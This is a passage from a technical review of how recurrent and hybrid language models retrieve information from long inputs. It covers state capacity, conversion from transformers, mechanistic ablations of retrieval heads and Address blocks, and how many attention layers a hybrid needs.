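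Storage capacity is an unlikely cause of the gap. Each layer of the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models has a state of 1,048,576 numbers, enough to store about 30,000 associations at Lindqvist and Orvieto's rate, and the test requires five. Allen-Zhu argues that the models have not learned to preserve those five while they process other text, a skill that a transformer doesn't need because its KV cache keeps every token. Much longer training or better data might teach them to do this. The delta rule made no consistent difference. At 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers scored 16.5 points below gated linear attention at 3 billion parameters and 1.6 points above it at 8 billion.

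Allen-Zhu also tried a two-step version, in which the prompt says that one person was born in the same year as another and the model must answer without writing out the intermediate step. Nearly all models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, even with no unrelated text. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, so the results on this harder test are not yet enough to rank the designs.

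### Converted models and streaming attention

Conversion gives a recurrent layer much less training in which to learn recall. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared converted models that keep no full-attention layers with a very simple alternative, the original model using streaming attention, which the paper calls sliding-window attention with sinks, and no further training.

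One comparison isolates the recurrent part fairly well. LoLCATs, a conversion method that needs only 40 million training tokens, combines linear attention with softmax attention over a recent window in the same layer. Both it and the streaming model started from Llama-3.1-8B and had a window of 256 tokens. The test was BABILong, which scatters simple facts such as "Mary travelled to the office" through the text of books and then asks where Mary is. Scores on its first task, which requires a single fact, fell as the text grew:

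| Total input | Full attention | Streaming attention | LoLCATs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 94% | 84% | 100% |
| 1,000 tokens | 88% | 21% | 22% |
| 2,000 tokens | 82% | 16% | 5% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74% | 12% | 3% |

If the linear part carried usable information from beyond the window, LoLCATs should have done better than the window alone. It was one point ahead at 1,000 tokens and nine points behind at 4,000. The linear part therefore contributed little or nothing to long-range retrieval here. Its output may have interfered with what the window supplied, but damage from the conversion training could also explain the lower score at 4,000 tokens. The LoLCATs scores come from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues. The 12% score doesn't show that streaming attention works at this distance, since a question about Mary's whereabouts has only a few possible answers.

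Needle tests, which are harder to pass by guessing, gave the same ranking. With a 512-token window and 4,000 tokens of input, streaming attention scored 19% to 23% on three versions of the test, LoLCATs 6% to 17%, and full attention almost 100%. If the needles were spread evenly, the window would contain the needle in about an eighth of the prompts. Some information may have travelled further by passing from window to window through successive layers.

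With longer conversion training, recurrent layers can beat streaming attention on some benchmarks. QRWKV7, a purely recurrent conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made with 350 to 700 million tokens, averaged 48.4% across all 20 BABILong tasks at 8,000 tokens. Streaming attention with a 512-token window scored 43.6%, and the original model scored 62.2%. A related conversion of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat streaming attention on LongBench by 27.3 to 17.4. But on a set of RULER tasks, the same 32-billion-parameter conversion scored 19.3%, compared with 26.7% for streaming attention and 99.9% for the original model. These recurrent layers kept some useful information from much earlier in the input, but rarely the exact items that RULER requires.

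The study also found that streaming attention with a window of 64 tokens kept 99% of the original models' average score on six standard short benchmarks, a common measure of whether a conversion succeeded. A converted model can therefore match the original on those tests and still have almost no long-range recall.

### More states, added lookup and a second reading

Spreading the text over several states can reduce interference. Log-linear attention, which Guo and colleagues introduced, groups the most recent tokens into small blocks and older ones into larger blocks, and keeps a separate state for each block. After 15 tokens, the blocks hold 8, 4, 2 and 1 tokens, from oldest to newest. The number of states, and therefore the memory they need, grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

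When 15 tokens are split into blocks of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first eight share one state. Islam and Cong add a second set of states with the block sizes reversed, and the layer learns how to weight the readings from the two sets. The first token then has a state to itself in the second set. Tokens in the middle gain less. The eighth, for example, still shares its state with seven others in both sets. At 6,144 tokens, this bilateral design needs up to 27 state matrices per head, compared with one in Mamba-2.

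Islam and Cong trained language models of 276 to 370 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. With 12 layers in each model, the scores were:

| Test | Mamba-2 | Log-linear | Bilateral | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 10.6% | 15.4% | 32.8% | 62.1% |
| SWDE | 20.6% | 24.9% | 29.8% | 37.4% |
| SQuAD completion | 28.2% | 31.2% | 33.5% | 33.7% |
| TriviaQA | 38.9% | 39.8% | 39.6% | 39.1% |

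The extra states help most on FDA, which is almost entirely a lookup task, and make no real difference on TriviaQA, where a model can often answer from its weights. On FDA, the bilateral model closes 43% of the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer. But the models in that comparison have equal depth, which gives the transformer only 276 million parameters and the bilateral model 366 million. When Islam and Cong matched the sizes of all the models to within about 2%, Mamba-2 scored 13.9%, the transformer scored 67.3%, and the bilateral model closed only 35% of the gap.

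Each language model was trained only once, and the results vary in ways the designs do not explain. On one needle test at 2,048 tokens, the 12-layer Mamba-2 scored 13.4% and the 13-layer version 98.6%. On another, the 12-layer version scored 33.6% and the 13-layer version 1.0%. One extra layer is unlikely to cause such large swings in both directions. The bilateral model's advantage over log-linear attention is more credible because it appeared on all six needle tests at all three lengths, whichever way the models were matched.

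A more direct remedy lets the recurrent layer look at the text again. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RESONA*, add a lookup step to selected layers:

1. The model divides the input into chunks, of 64 tokens in their synthetic tests, and computes one vector for each chunk.
2. At each position, the layer turns its current output into a query and finds the chunks whose vectors are most similar, considering only chunks that end before that position.
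3. An attention step reads the individual tokens in those chunks.
4. The layer mixes the result with its ordinary recurrent output.

In tests with small four-layer models, this raised Mamba's accuracy on a basic recall task from 76.7% to 99.9%. On a "fuzzy" version, where a key or value can span several tokens, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 63.4%. Mamba-2 gained little on the basic task, where it already scored 96.4%, but its fuzzy score rose from 21.1% to 62.9%. Mamba's score on a task that tests compression did not change.

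To look up individual tokens, Resona must keep the input, or vectors computed from it, and that store grows with the text, so these gains do not come from a better fixed-size memory. Resona is closer to a hybrid with sparse attention, which reads a few selected chunks instead of every token. Its added steps also have weights that the plain recurrent models lack.

Reading the prompt twice, the remedy described earlier, needs no change to the model. But the usual explanation for why this helps assumes that a recurrent layer stores different information once it has processed the question.

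### Whether models store what they will need

Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, tested that assumption. Their models read a list of short fictional biographies and then answered a question about one person, such as what their phone number was. In some prompts, a sentence before the list named the person the question would be about. A model that can select what to keep should benefit from that sentence, particularly when the list is too long to store in full.

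The announcement made little difference for most models. With 16 biographies (about 1,300 tokens), it changed accuracy by no more than a few points in DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, gated linear attention and several other models with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy without it was only 5% to 10%, so they had ample room to improve. The exception was RWKV-7, a recurrent family that also uses a matrix-shaped state. The largest gain for its 13.3-billion-parameter version was 52 points, with 128 biographies.

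Even RWKV-7 relied on matching words. Its recall improved when the announcement gave a person's full name or an exact detail from the biography, but not when it gave initials or a birth decade. An instruction to ignore a person raised recall of that person by 35 points, compared with 46 for an instruction to remember them. If other recurrent models respond to questions as weakly as they did to these announcements, part of the benefit of reading twice must come from seeing the document again. That would also explain why a transformer gained almost as much.

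Park and Yang then finetuned the models on 12,000 lists with truthful announcements. With 256 biographies, RWKV-7's recall of the announced person rose from 8% to 97%. Its recall without an announcement also rose, from 13% to 84% with 64 biographies, even though every training list had included one. Finetuning did not enlarge the state, so the original model had used it poorly. Gated DeltaNet's recall reached 84% to 93% with an announcement on lists of up to 256 biographies but remained at 12% to 17% without one.

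Capacity does limit recall in some cases, as small models trained from scratch show. The task was to recall items from a list of random key-value records, and the main RWKV-7 model had a state of 16,384 numbers across its four layers. After training on up to 1,024 records, it recalled 95% of announced items at that length and 7.5% of the others. Training on longer lists extended recall of announced items, but recall of the others always fell along the same curve. On lists of 128 records, announcing an item raised recall by 77 points in a model with half the main model's state, by 28 points in the main model, and by almost nothing in a model with four times the main model's state.

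A large state can also keep a model from learning to store records selectively. When trained on up to 512 records, the largest model gained at most 4 points from an announcement, because it could store most of the records anyway. When trained on up to 1,024, it gained as much as 79 points. Each setting had only one training run.

The phrase "less memory helps" in the title of Park and Yang's paper refers mainly to predicting missing input rather than to retrieval. They trained models only to repeat a random selection of pixels from handwritten digits. RWKV-7 also learned to predict the missing pixels, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, while a transformer learned only to copy and scored 0.50. On the pixels that the models had seen, the transformer was perfect and RWKV-7 scored 0.97. Compression led the recurrent model to learn the shapes of digits but made its recall slightly less accurate.

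### Capacity or learning

The comparisons differ in what they hold constant, and this affects how far each can separate the two explanations.

| Comparison | Parameters | Training data | State size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years (Allen-Zhu) | Matched | Same | Equal among recurrent designs |
| Bilateral language models (Islam and Cong) | Within about 2% in one set | Same | Not matched |
| LoLCATs and streaming attention (Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues) | Same original model | Extra training only for LoLCATs | Same window; LoLCATs also has a recurrent state |
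| Pretrained models with announcements (Park and Yang) | Not matched | Different | Not matched |
| RWKV-7 before and after finetuning (Park and Yang) | Same model | Finetuning added | Unchanged |

When recurrent layers fail to recall a few facts from a few thousand tokens of ordinary text, the evidence points mainly to what they have learned rather than limited capacity. The birth-year test needs only a tiny fraction of the state, and finetuning greatly improved RWKV-7's recall without enlarging the state. Capacity matters when the state is small and the text contains hundreds of items, any of which the model might have to recall. The bilateral results fit either explanation, because extra states add storage and also make it easier to keep items apart.

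Better training may narrow the gap at moderate lengths, but nobody has shown that it can do so for every design. Gated linear attention gained little from the same finetuning that helped RWKV-7. Allen-Zhu also notes that we cannot tell from accuracy scores whether a recurrent model fails to store a fact or stores it but fails to retrieve it.

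## Which heads and layers carry out retrieval

Researchers intervene while a model runs to find where retrieval takes place, because accuracy scores cannot show this. They switch off a head or a layer to see which abilities the model loses, or copy a vector from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. These experiments show that a small number of attention heads carry out the lookup and that, in hybrids, recurrent layers help determine what those heads attend to.

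### Retrieval heads in full-attention models

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu et al., 2024) measured how often each attention head copies from the input. In a needle test, each time the model writes a token of the needle, a head gets credit if its largest attention weight is on that same token inside the needle in the input. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit, so a head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

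Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Across four model families, 45% to 73% of heads scored zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. When the researchers switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, roughly 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50%. Switching off random heads lowered it much less.

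Retrieval heads partly compensate for one another. When only the strongest were switched off, a model might return part of the needle, such as the advice to eat a sandwich but not which park to eat it in. When more were switched off, it made up an answer. Switching off retrieval heads in a version of Mistral-7B also lowered its scores on questions about real, recent news articles by up to 23.1%.

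This retrieval score counts only exact copying. A head that attends to "Paris" and leads the model to write "France" would get no credit, even though the answer depends on that head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore ranks heads by how much their output from the needle's position raises the score of the correct answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) measures how much attention flows from the question to the relevant part of the text. It identified these heads using 70 examples of ordinary question answering, and switching them off hurt performance on needle tests more than switching off the original retrieval heads. A score based on copying could also miss the heads that match a summary to its passage in LongBench's passage retrieval task.

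### How two heads look up a value

Suppose a prompt contains a dictionary with one entry per line, including "scallops:50", and ends by asking for the value of "scallops". A single attention head cannot retrieve the value from the raw tokens. If it attends to "scallops" in the dictionary, it reads a vector that contains nothing about 50, because the number comes later and information only passes from earlier tokens to later ones. The number's own vector initially contains nothing about scallops, so some token after the key has to collect information about both.

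Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that language models do this in two steps, which they call gather and aggregate. The scallops entry is the example in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026), a later paper that uses such heads to design hybrids:

1. A gather head works at the end of each line. At the newline character after "scallops:50", it attends to the tokens of that line and writes a summary of them into the newline's vector, which then holds both the key and its value.
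2. An aggregate head in a later layer works at the last token of the prompt. Its query represents "scallops", and it compares this query with the keys at all the newlines. The newline after "scallops:50" matches best and receives most of the weight, so the head's output carries "50" to the position where the model writes its answer.

Bick and colleagues located the two heads with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered with a letter. A model that knows the right answer must still look up which letter stands next to it. They removed all layers of Llama-3.1-8B after layer 17 (counting from 0) and kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers, a gather head in layer 16 and an aggregate head in layer 17. This reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while the model's average on six tests of general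 knowledge stayed at 39%.

Removing one head does less harm when the rest of the model is present. The complete Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 85.6% of questions about a 20-entry dictionary. It scored 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads must be able to do some of the same work. Removing the aggregate head lowered accuracy more when the dictionary was larger. When Bick and colleagues removed 20 heads that mattered for this task, scores fell from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU and from 90.8% to 79.5% on SWDE.

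Purely recurrent models use the same two steps, but less precisely. Bick and colleagues tested reduced versions of Llama, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, a conversion of Llama to Mamba-2 layers. They restricted gather heads to reading within their own segment and aggregate heads to reading the last token of each segment, and MMLU accuracy did not change in any of the three models. Without these restrictions, the recurrent heads spread some of their weight over neighbouring tokens. Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) also finds that Mamba can fail to select the right information when the question comes before the text and the model therefore has little to store.

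A replacement experiment shows how much the aggregate step matters in conversion. Bick and colleagues converted each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately and assembled the results without further training the whole model. The converted model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to the original's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. Restoring the original layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%, and restoring only that layer's main aggregate head raised it to 44%. Restoring one of the other layers instead usually made little difference or lowered the score.

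### Switching off attention in hybrid models

Hybrids trained from scratch do the aggregate step in their attention layers. Zamba2-7B consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers and reuses two distinct attention layers at different depths. Bick and colleagues prevented nine of its attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the final position, without changing the recurrent layers. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on knowledge tests stayed at 70%.

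In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) make the stronger claim that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. They tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of RecurrentGemma, whose attention layers have a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has full attention in 4 of its 32 layers. They hid the needle, a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, at ten depths in essays of up to 4,096 tokens.

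Researchers kept only the $k$ heads in each attention layer whose attention was most concentrated on a few tokens, and set the output of the others to zero. Some retrieval survived with few heads, and accuracy collapsed only below about 4 of 32 heads per layer in Jamba, 2 of 16 in the larger RecurrentGemma and 1 of 10 in the smaller one. With no heads, they reported 0% accuracy for all three models. Zani, Michalak and Abreu had already found this for the smaller RecurrentGemma in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*.

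Michalak's thesis, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, reports that putting the text and question into the prompt twice, which helps some purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval in Jamba without attention. The model scored about 3% in this comparison. In the thesis, the version of Jamba with five heads per layer, which the paper describes as nearly perfect at retrieval, had a needle score 16.4% lower than the complete model's and an MMLU score 7.4% lower. Removing all attention lowered the MMLU score by about 42 points, to near the level of guessing, but lowered the score on GLUE, a set of easier language tasks, by only 6.6 points.

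Michalak and Abreu also changed individual attention weights in the smaller RecurrentGemma. Hiding the needle from attention while the model wrote its answer reduced accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%. Hiding everything except the needle raised it to 85.7%, so the surrounding text had been drawing attention away from the needle. When all the needle's tokens received equal weight, accuracy was again 3.7%. This suggests that a head must single out the right token at each step, though they acknowledge that they did not examine this manipulation thoroughly.

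All of these interventions act on attention. They show that the models need attention to retrieve the needle, but they do not rule out a contribution from the recurrent layers. If a lookup needs both attention and the recurrent layers, removing either would reduce accuracy to zero.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of memory more directly, by erasing either the KV cache or the recurrent state after a hybrid had read a text but before it read the question. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the KV cache alone preserved 64% to 98% of normal accuracy at finding a dictionary value or an item at a given position in a list. With only the recurrent state, accuracy was zero, even for short lists. An instruction to answer in a particular language showed the opposite pattern. With only the KV cache,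 the models could name the requested language but almost never used it.

Erasing one memory creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could itself cause failures, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text and was in the language requested in the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) finds a similar division in Qwen3.5, where removing attention harms answering questions from a text more, and removing recurrent layers harms predicting ordinary text more.

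The recurrent state keeps a rough record of what the model has read. With only that state, models often wrongly confirmed that "sleep" had been in a list that contained "bed", "pillow" and "dream". They also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". These errors would make the state a poor source for an exact answer. But the recurrent layers still processed the question normally in all of these tests, so they could have helped attention find the right item.

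### How recurrent layers form the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, intervened in the recurrent layers themselves. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", a question such as "What is the value of mango?", and the start of the reply, so that the next token had to be the value. They wrote 100 prompts in each of three formats: a plain dictionary, a bulleted list with a reworded question, and sentences with the value first ("iron is the value of elder").

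The main experiments use two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0. Qwen3.5 has one full-attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, and each Granite model has 4 full-attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. All four models answered at least 99% of the plain questions correctly.

Because the task is so simple, researchers can change which key the question names and keep everything else the same. But the task does not test long inputs, answers of several tokens or matches by meaning. Every value is a single token from a set of 20 colours and materials, and eight pairs are far too few to fill the recurrent state.

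Zeng and colleagues first cut off the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B after each layer in turn and read the answer from the layers that remained. They scaled accuracy so that 0 matches guessing among the eight values and 1 matches the complete model. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 0 until they kept layer 19, a full-attention layer, and then jumped to 0.67. General knowledge improved gradually with depth. With 24 layers, the model had 94% of its retrieval performance but only 47% of its knowledge performance. This test shows where the answer first becomes readable, but earlier layers may have done much of the computation leading to it.

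#### The first block

To test that preparation, they set the output of recurrent layers to zero while leaving the feed-forward networks and all attention layers in place. They usually did this for a block of three consecutive recurrent layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, two blocks stood out:

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Layer 19's attention to the right entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% |
| 0–2 | 1% | 6% |
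| 16–18 | 100% | 6% |

Removing layer 0 alone left accuracy at 5% in this model and at 5% or less in the others, so a hybrid's attention layers retrieve almost nothing without the first recurrent layer. Much of this damage is not specific to retrieval, since setting the first block's output to zero also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.6 to 1,059.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, found the same weak point, layer 0, in Qwen3.5-0.8B. They removed six random layers at a time, including the feed-forward networks. Perplexity averaged 350 in the trials that kept layer 0, but reached 204,370 in a trial that removed it, a level at which a model would fail almost any task.

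Retrieval needs only a simple operation from the first block. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%, although perplexity remained at 44.7. They call this block Encode because it puts each token's identity into a form that later layers can use. They compare it to the gather step, but a map that treats every token separately cannot combine a key with its value. The model with the linear map must therefore combine them somewhere between the first block and layer 19, but the experiments do not show where.

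#### The block before the lookup

Layers 16 to 18 form the recurrent block just before layer 19, the attention layer where the answer appears. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, one about "banana" and the other about "ginger". They copied the block's output at the final token from the banana run into the ginger run. The model then gave banana's value in 99% of the plain prompts and in 97% and 98% of the prompts in the other two formats, and layer 19's attention moved to banana's entry. Copying the output of any other recurrent block never switched the answer to banana's value. Zeng and colleagues call layers 16 to 18 the Address block because their output determines which entry the model looks up.

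The block could do this by changing either the query at the final token or the keys in the dictionary. Zeng and colleagues recomputed layer 19's attention with one of the two taken from a run without the block:

- With both intact, the right entry received about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry.
- With the keys from the run without the block, it received about 120 times as much and still always came first.
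- With the query from that run, it received only about 4 times as much and came first in about half of the prompts.

The Address block therefore mainly shapes the query. The information the model needs is already in the block's recurrent state before the last token. When Zeng and colleagues copied only that state, just before the last token, the answer changed in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token had no effect.

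A fixed-size memory can do this easily because the state only has to keep one word from a question the model has just read, while the dictionary stays in the KV cache. This division also explains how the findings of Zeng and colleagues fit with the earlier ablations. Michalak and Abreu removed the attention that performs the lookup, so the model could not read the stored text. Afendulev and colleagues erased the recurrent state built from the text but let the model process the question normally, so the recurrent layers could still form a query.

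The same mechanism appears in Granite 4.0, although its larger version looks up the answer in two attention layers, each with its own Address block. Zeng and colleagues also exchanged these blocks between model families using linear maps to translate between their vectors. Granite4.0-1B scored 92% with the Address block from Qwen3.5-0.8B in place of its own, compared with 1% when its block was missing. A linear map without the recurrent layers reached only 24%. The exchange from Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B worked less well, raising accuracy only from 35% to 46%.

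#### Later layers that compensate

Removing layers 16 to 18 stopped layer 19 from finding the right entry, but Qwen3.5-9B still answered every plain prompt correctly. Attention layers 23 and 27 recovered the answer, because later recurrent blocks also carry a weaker signal of which key the question named. The model's preference for the right value over an alternative still fell by about half, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the role of layers 16 to 18.

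Whether such a backup exists varies among the Qwen3.5 models. The figures below are averages over the three prompt formats:

| Model | Attention layers that the Address blocks guide | Accuracy without the Address blocks | Answers redirected by copying their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15, 19, 23 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 15, 19, 23 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 19, 23, 27 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 19, 23, 27 | 92% | 98% |
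| 27B | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 27, 31, 35 | 34% | 75% |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, a single Address block guides all the attention layers involved, because the first of these layers passes its result to the later ones. In the two largest models, several blocks guide different attention layers, and copying the output of only one block does not redirect the answer. The 27-billion-parameter model can do this task without any of its five Address blocks, so it must have another way to form the query. The 35B-A3B model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, depends much more on its Address blocks. With only one model of each kind at this scale, it is unclear whether the difference comes from the design.

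### Lookups by recurrent layers themselves

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found a similar division of labour with a harder task. A prompt lists 17 facts, including that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and asks where the ball is. The question does not mention Alice, so the model has to work out that she is the key before it can look up the place.

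Kale and colleagues copied the final token's vector at each layer into a prompt with different facts and recorded which answer became more likely. In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA hybrid, 4 attention layers out of 28 attention and recurrent layers produced 95% of the change from key to answer. Swapping the outputs of certain recurrent layers between a prompt about Alice and one about Bob moved part of the lookup from Alice's place to Bob's. Eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced almost all of the copied vector's effect on the lookup. In Granite-H, the best eight heads accounted for 69% to 75% of the effect.

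Another experiment tested whether recurrent layers after the last attention layer can look up a fact on their own. Those layers received a recurrent state from a prompt in which Alice was in the kitchen, while the rest of the model had read that she was in the garden. In four of seven hybrids, the substituted state multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. A control showed that the layers found the place by its key rather than by its position in the list.

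These results contradict the claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention in all hybrids. The effect is small, however, and "garden" normally remained the model's first choice because attention had already put it well ahead. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the altered memory put "kitchen" ahead in an additional 22% of prompts for Nemotron-H and an additional 1% to 11% for the other three models.

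RecurrentGemma may have no such backup, because its recurrent layers update a vector element by element and store no key-value products that could be searched with a query. Even in Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the facts were numbers instead of places, and many needle tests use numbers as the answers.

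## How many attention layers a hybrid needs

Trained hybrids usually keep more than one or two full-attention layers, even though a few heads carry out most of the lookup and one layer can in theory handle a single lookup. Converted hybrids seem to need more attention than those trained from scratch.

### The attention budget in converted models

In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted two 3-billion-parameter models into hybrids that kept anywhere from one full-attention layer to all but one. The models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (36 layers) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers). For each number of layers, they kept the ones that, when restored to full attention one at a time, brought the hybrid's predictions closest to the original model's.

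RULER scores rose steadily with the number of attention layers, but the average on five commonsense tests hardly changed. On those tests, which have short prompts and require little lookup, a hybrid with a single attention layer came close to the original model. A version of the Qwen model with only a 16-token sliding window also did well on them.

With Gated DeltaNet in the other layers, the RULER scores at selected budgets were:

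| Share of layers with full attention | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| 12.5% | 57.3% | 66.2% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| 33% | 81.2% | 87.3% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| All (the original model) | 89.3% | 91.7% |

In the Qwen model, the first five attention layers add 54 points, the next four add 20, and the remaining 27 add only 5. The Llama model needs a larger share of its attention layers. With a quarter of them, it still scores 14 points below the original.

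Simple fact extraction can require fewer attention layers than the tasks in RULER. On FDA, the Llama hybrid scored 73.1% with attention in an eighth of its layers and 76.0% with attention in half of them, while its RULER score rose by 29 points over the same range. The Qwen hybrid's FDA score rose more, from 60.3% to 80.0%, so the number of attention layers at which a task stops improving also depends on the model.

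Small models may need a larger share of attention layers. When a quarter of their layers used attention, converted Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters kept 62%, 94% and 91% of their original RULER scores, respectively. When a third of their layers used attention, they kept 80%, 95% and 96%.

The design of the recurrent layers also matters when few attention layers remain. Li and colleagues kept attention in the same quarter of the layers and used gated linear attention instead of Gated DeltaNet in the rest. The RULER score fell from 75.4% to 69.3% for Llama and from 86.3% to 84.1% for Qwen. When they kept attention in half the layers, selected separately for each design, the two designs scored within about a point of each other.

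### Needle tests up to 131,072 tokens

The RULER inputs in those experiments were shorter than 10,000 tokens. To test longer ones, Li and colleagues gave needle tests to the Qwen hybrid with nine attention layers out of 36:

| Input length in tokens | Original model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| 16,384 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 32,768 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 99.4% |
| 131,072 | 95.4% | 68.4% |

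Nine attention layers were enough to find the needle in inputs of up to 65,536 tokens, even though the conversion used much shorter texts. At 131,072 tokens, the hybrid missed the needle in about 32% of cases and the original model in about 5%.

The experiment tested only one number of attention layers, so it doesn't show whether adding more would close the gap at 131,072 tokens or whether the hybrid needed training on longer texts. A plain needle is also easy to find, as Allen-Zhu's birth-year test showed. The hybrid scored 5 points below the original model on RULER at lengths where it found essentially every needle.

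### Hybrids trained from scratch

Early hybrids varied widely in how many replacement layers they had for each attention layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples ranging from StripedHyena, which had one, to Jamba, which had seven. An 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 hybrid that Waleffe and colleagues built in 2024 falls between them. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often chose the ratio with the lowest training loss, which mainly reflects performance on short text.

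To compare ratios directly, they trained 72 models with six recurrent designs. Half had 340 million parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens, and half had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion. The smaller models scored too low on RULER for a useful comparison. In the table, the benchmark column averages all six designs at both sizes, and the RULER column averages the four designs with meaningful recall scores.

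| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Standard benchmarks | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | 47.2% | 25.6% |
| 24 | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| 12 | 47.8% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 47.9% | 39.7% |

As in the converted models, recall depends on how many attention layers a model has, while general benchmark scores barely change. Wang and colleagues write in their summary that recall nearly doubles as the number of recurrent layers per attention layer falls from 24 to 3, but these averages rise by only about a sixth. Scores for individual designs also don't change steadily with the ratio. DeltaNet scored 41.7% at 24 to 1, 35.2% at 12 to 1 and 42.6% at 3 to 1, though these swings may be noise from single training runs.

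The best hybrids slightly beat the transformer's RULER average of 42.3%. Gated DeltaNet reached 44.0% with three recurrent layers per attention layer, and HGRN2, a gated design without the delta rule, reached 43.4% with six. These results are the basis for recommending a ratio between three and six to one. But the transformer was a weak baseline. It scored only 55.9% on the single-needle tasks, which larger transformers solve almost perfectly, and all the models had a context window of 2,048 tokens. The recommended ratios may not be enough to match a strong transformer on long inputs.

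Hybrids with RetNet layers, whose state fades at a fixed rate, stayed near zero on RULER despite having attention layers. Wang and colleagues treat Lightning Attention as the same mechanism as RetNet, yet several companies have built large hybrids with it, so the failure may be specific to small models or to this training setup.

*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compared ratios of Mamba-2 to attention layers in hybrids with about 1 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens. Loss was lowest, at 2.725, with equal numbers of each layer type. It rose to 2.735 with about five Mamba-2 layers per attention layer and to 2.741 with twelve, but was still lower than for the pure transformer (2.750) and pure Mamba-2 (2.758).

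One recommendation is to use equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers for the best quality, or about five Mamba-2 layers per attention layer as a compromise with speed. At 8,000 tokens, a transformer with 16 attention layers needs 256 MiB of cache, while a hybrid with two attention layers and 11 Mamba-2 layers needs 43 MiB.

Those two attention layers also helped retrieval a lot. After training on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, the hybrid could still find a 7-digit number in inputs about 1.5 times as long. The transformer failed almost completely beyond its training length, which Bae and colleagues attribute to its position encoding. When they finetuned the models on TriviaQA, pure Mamba-2 scored 36.5, the hybrid 51.7 and the transformer 51.9. Their main needle comparison included hybrids only at the five-to-one ratio, so it does not show how much each additional attention layer improves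 retrieval.

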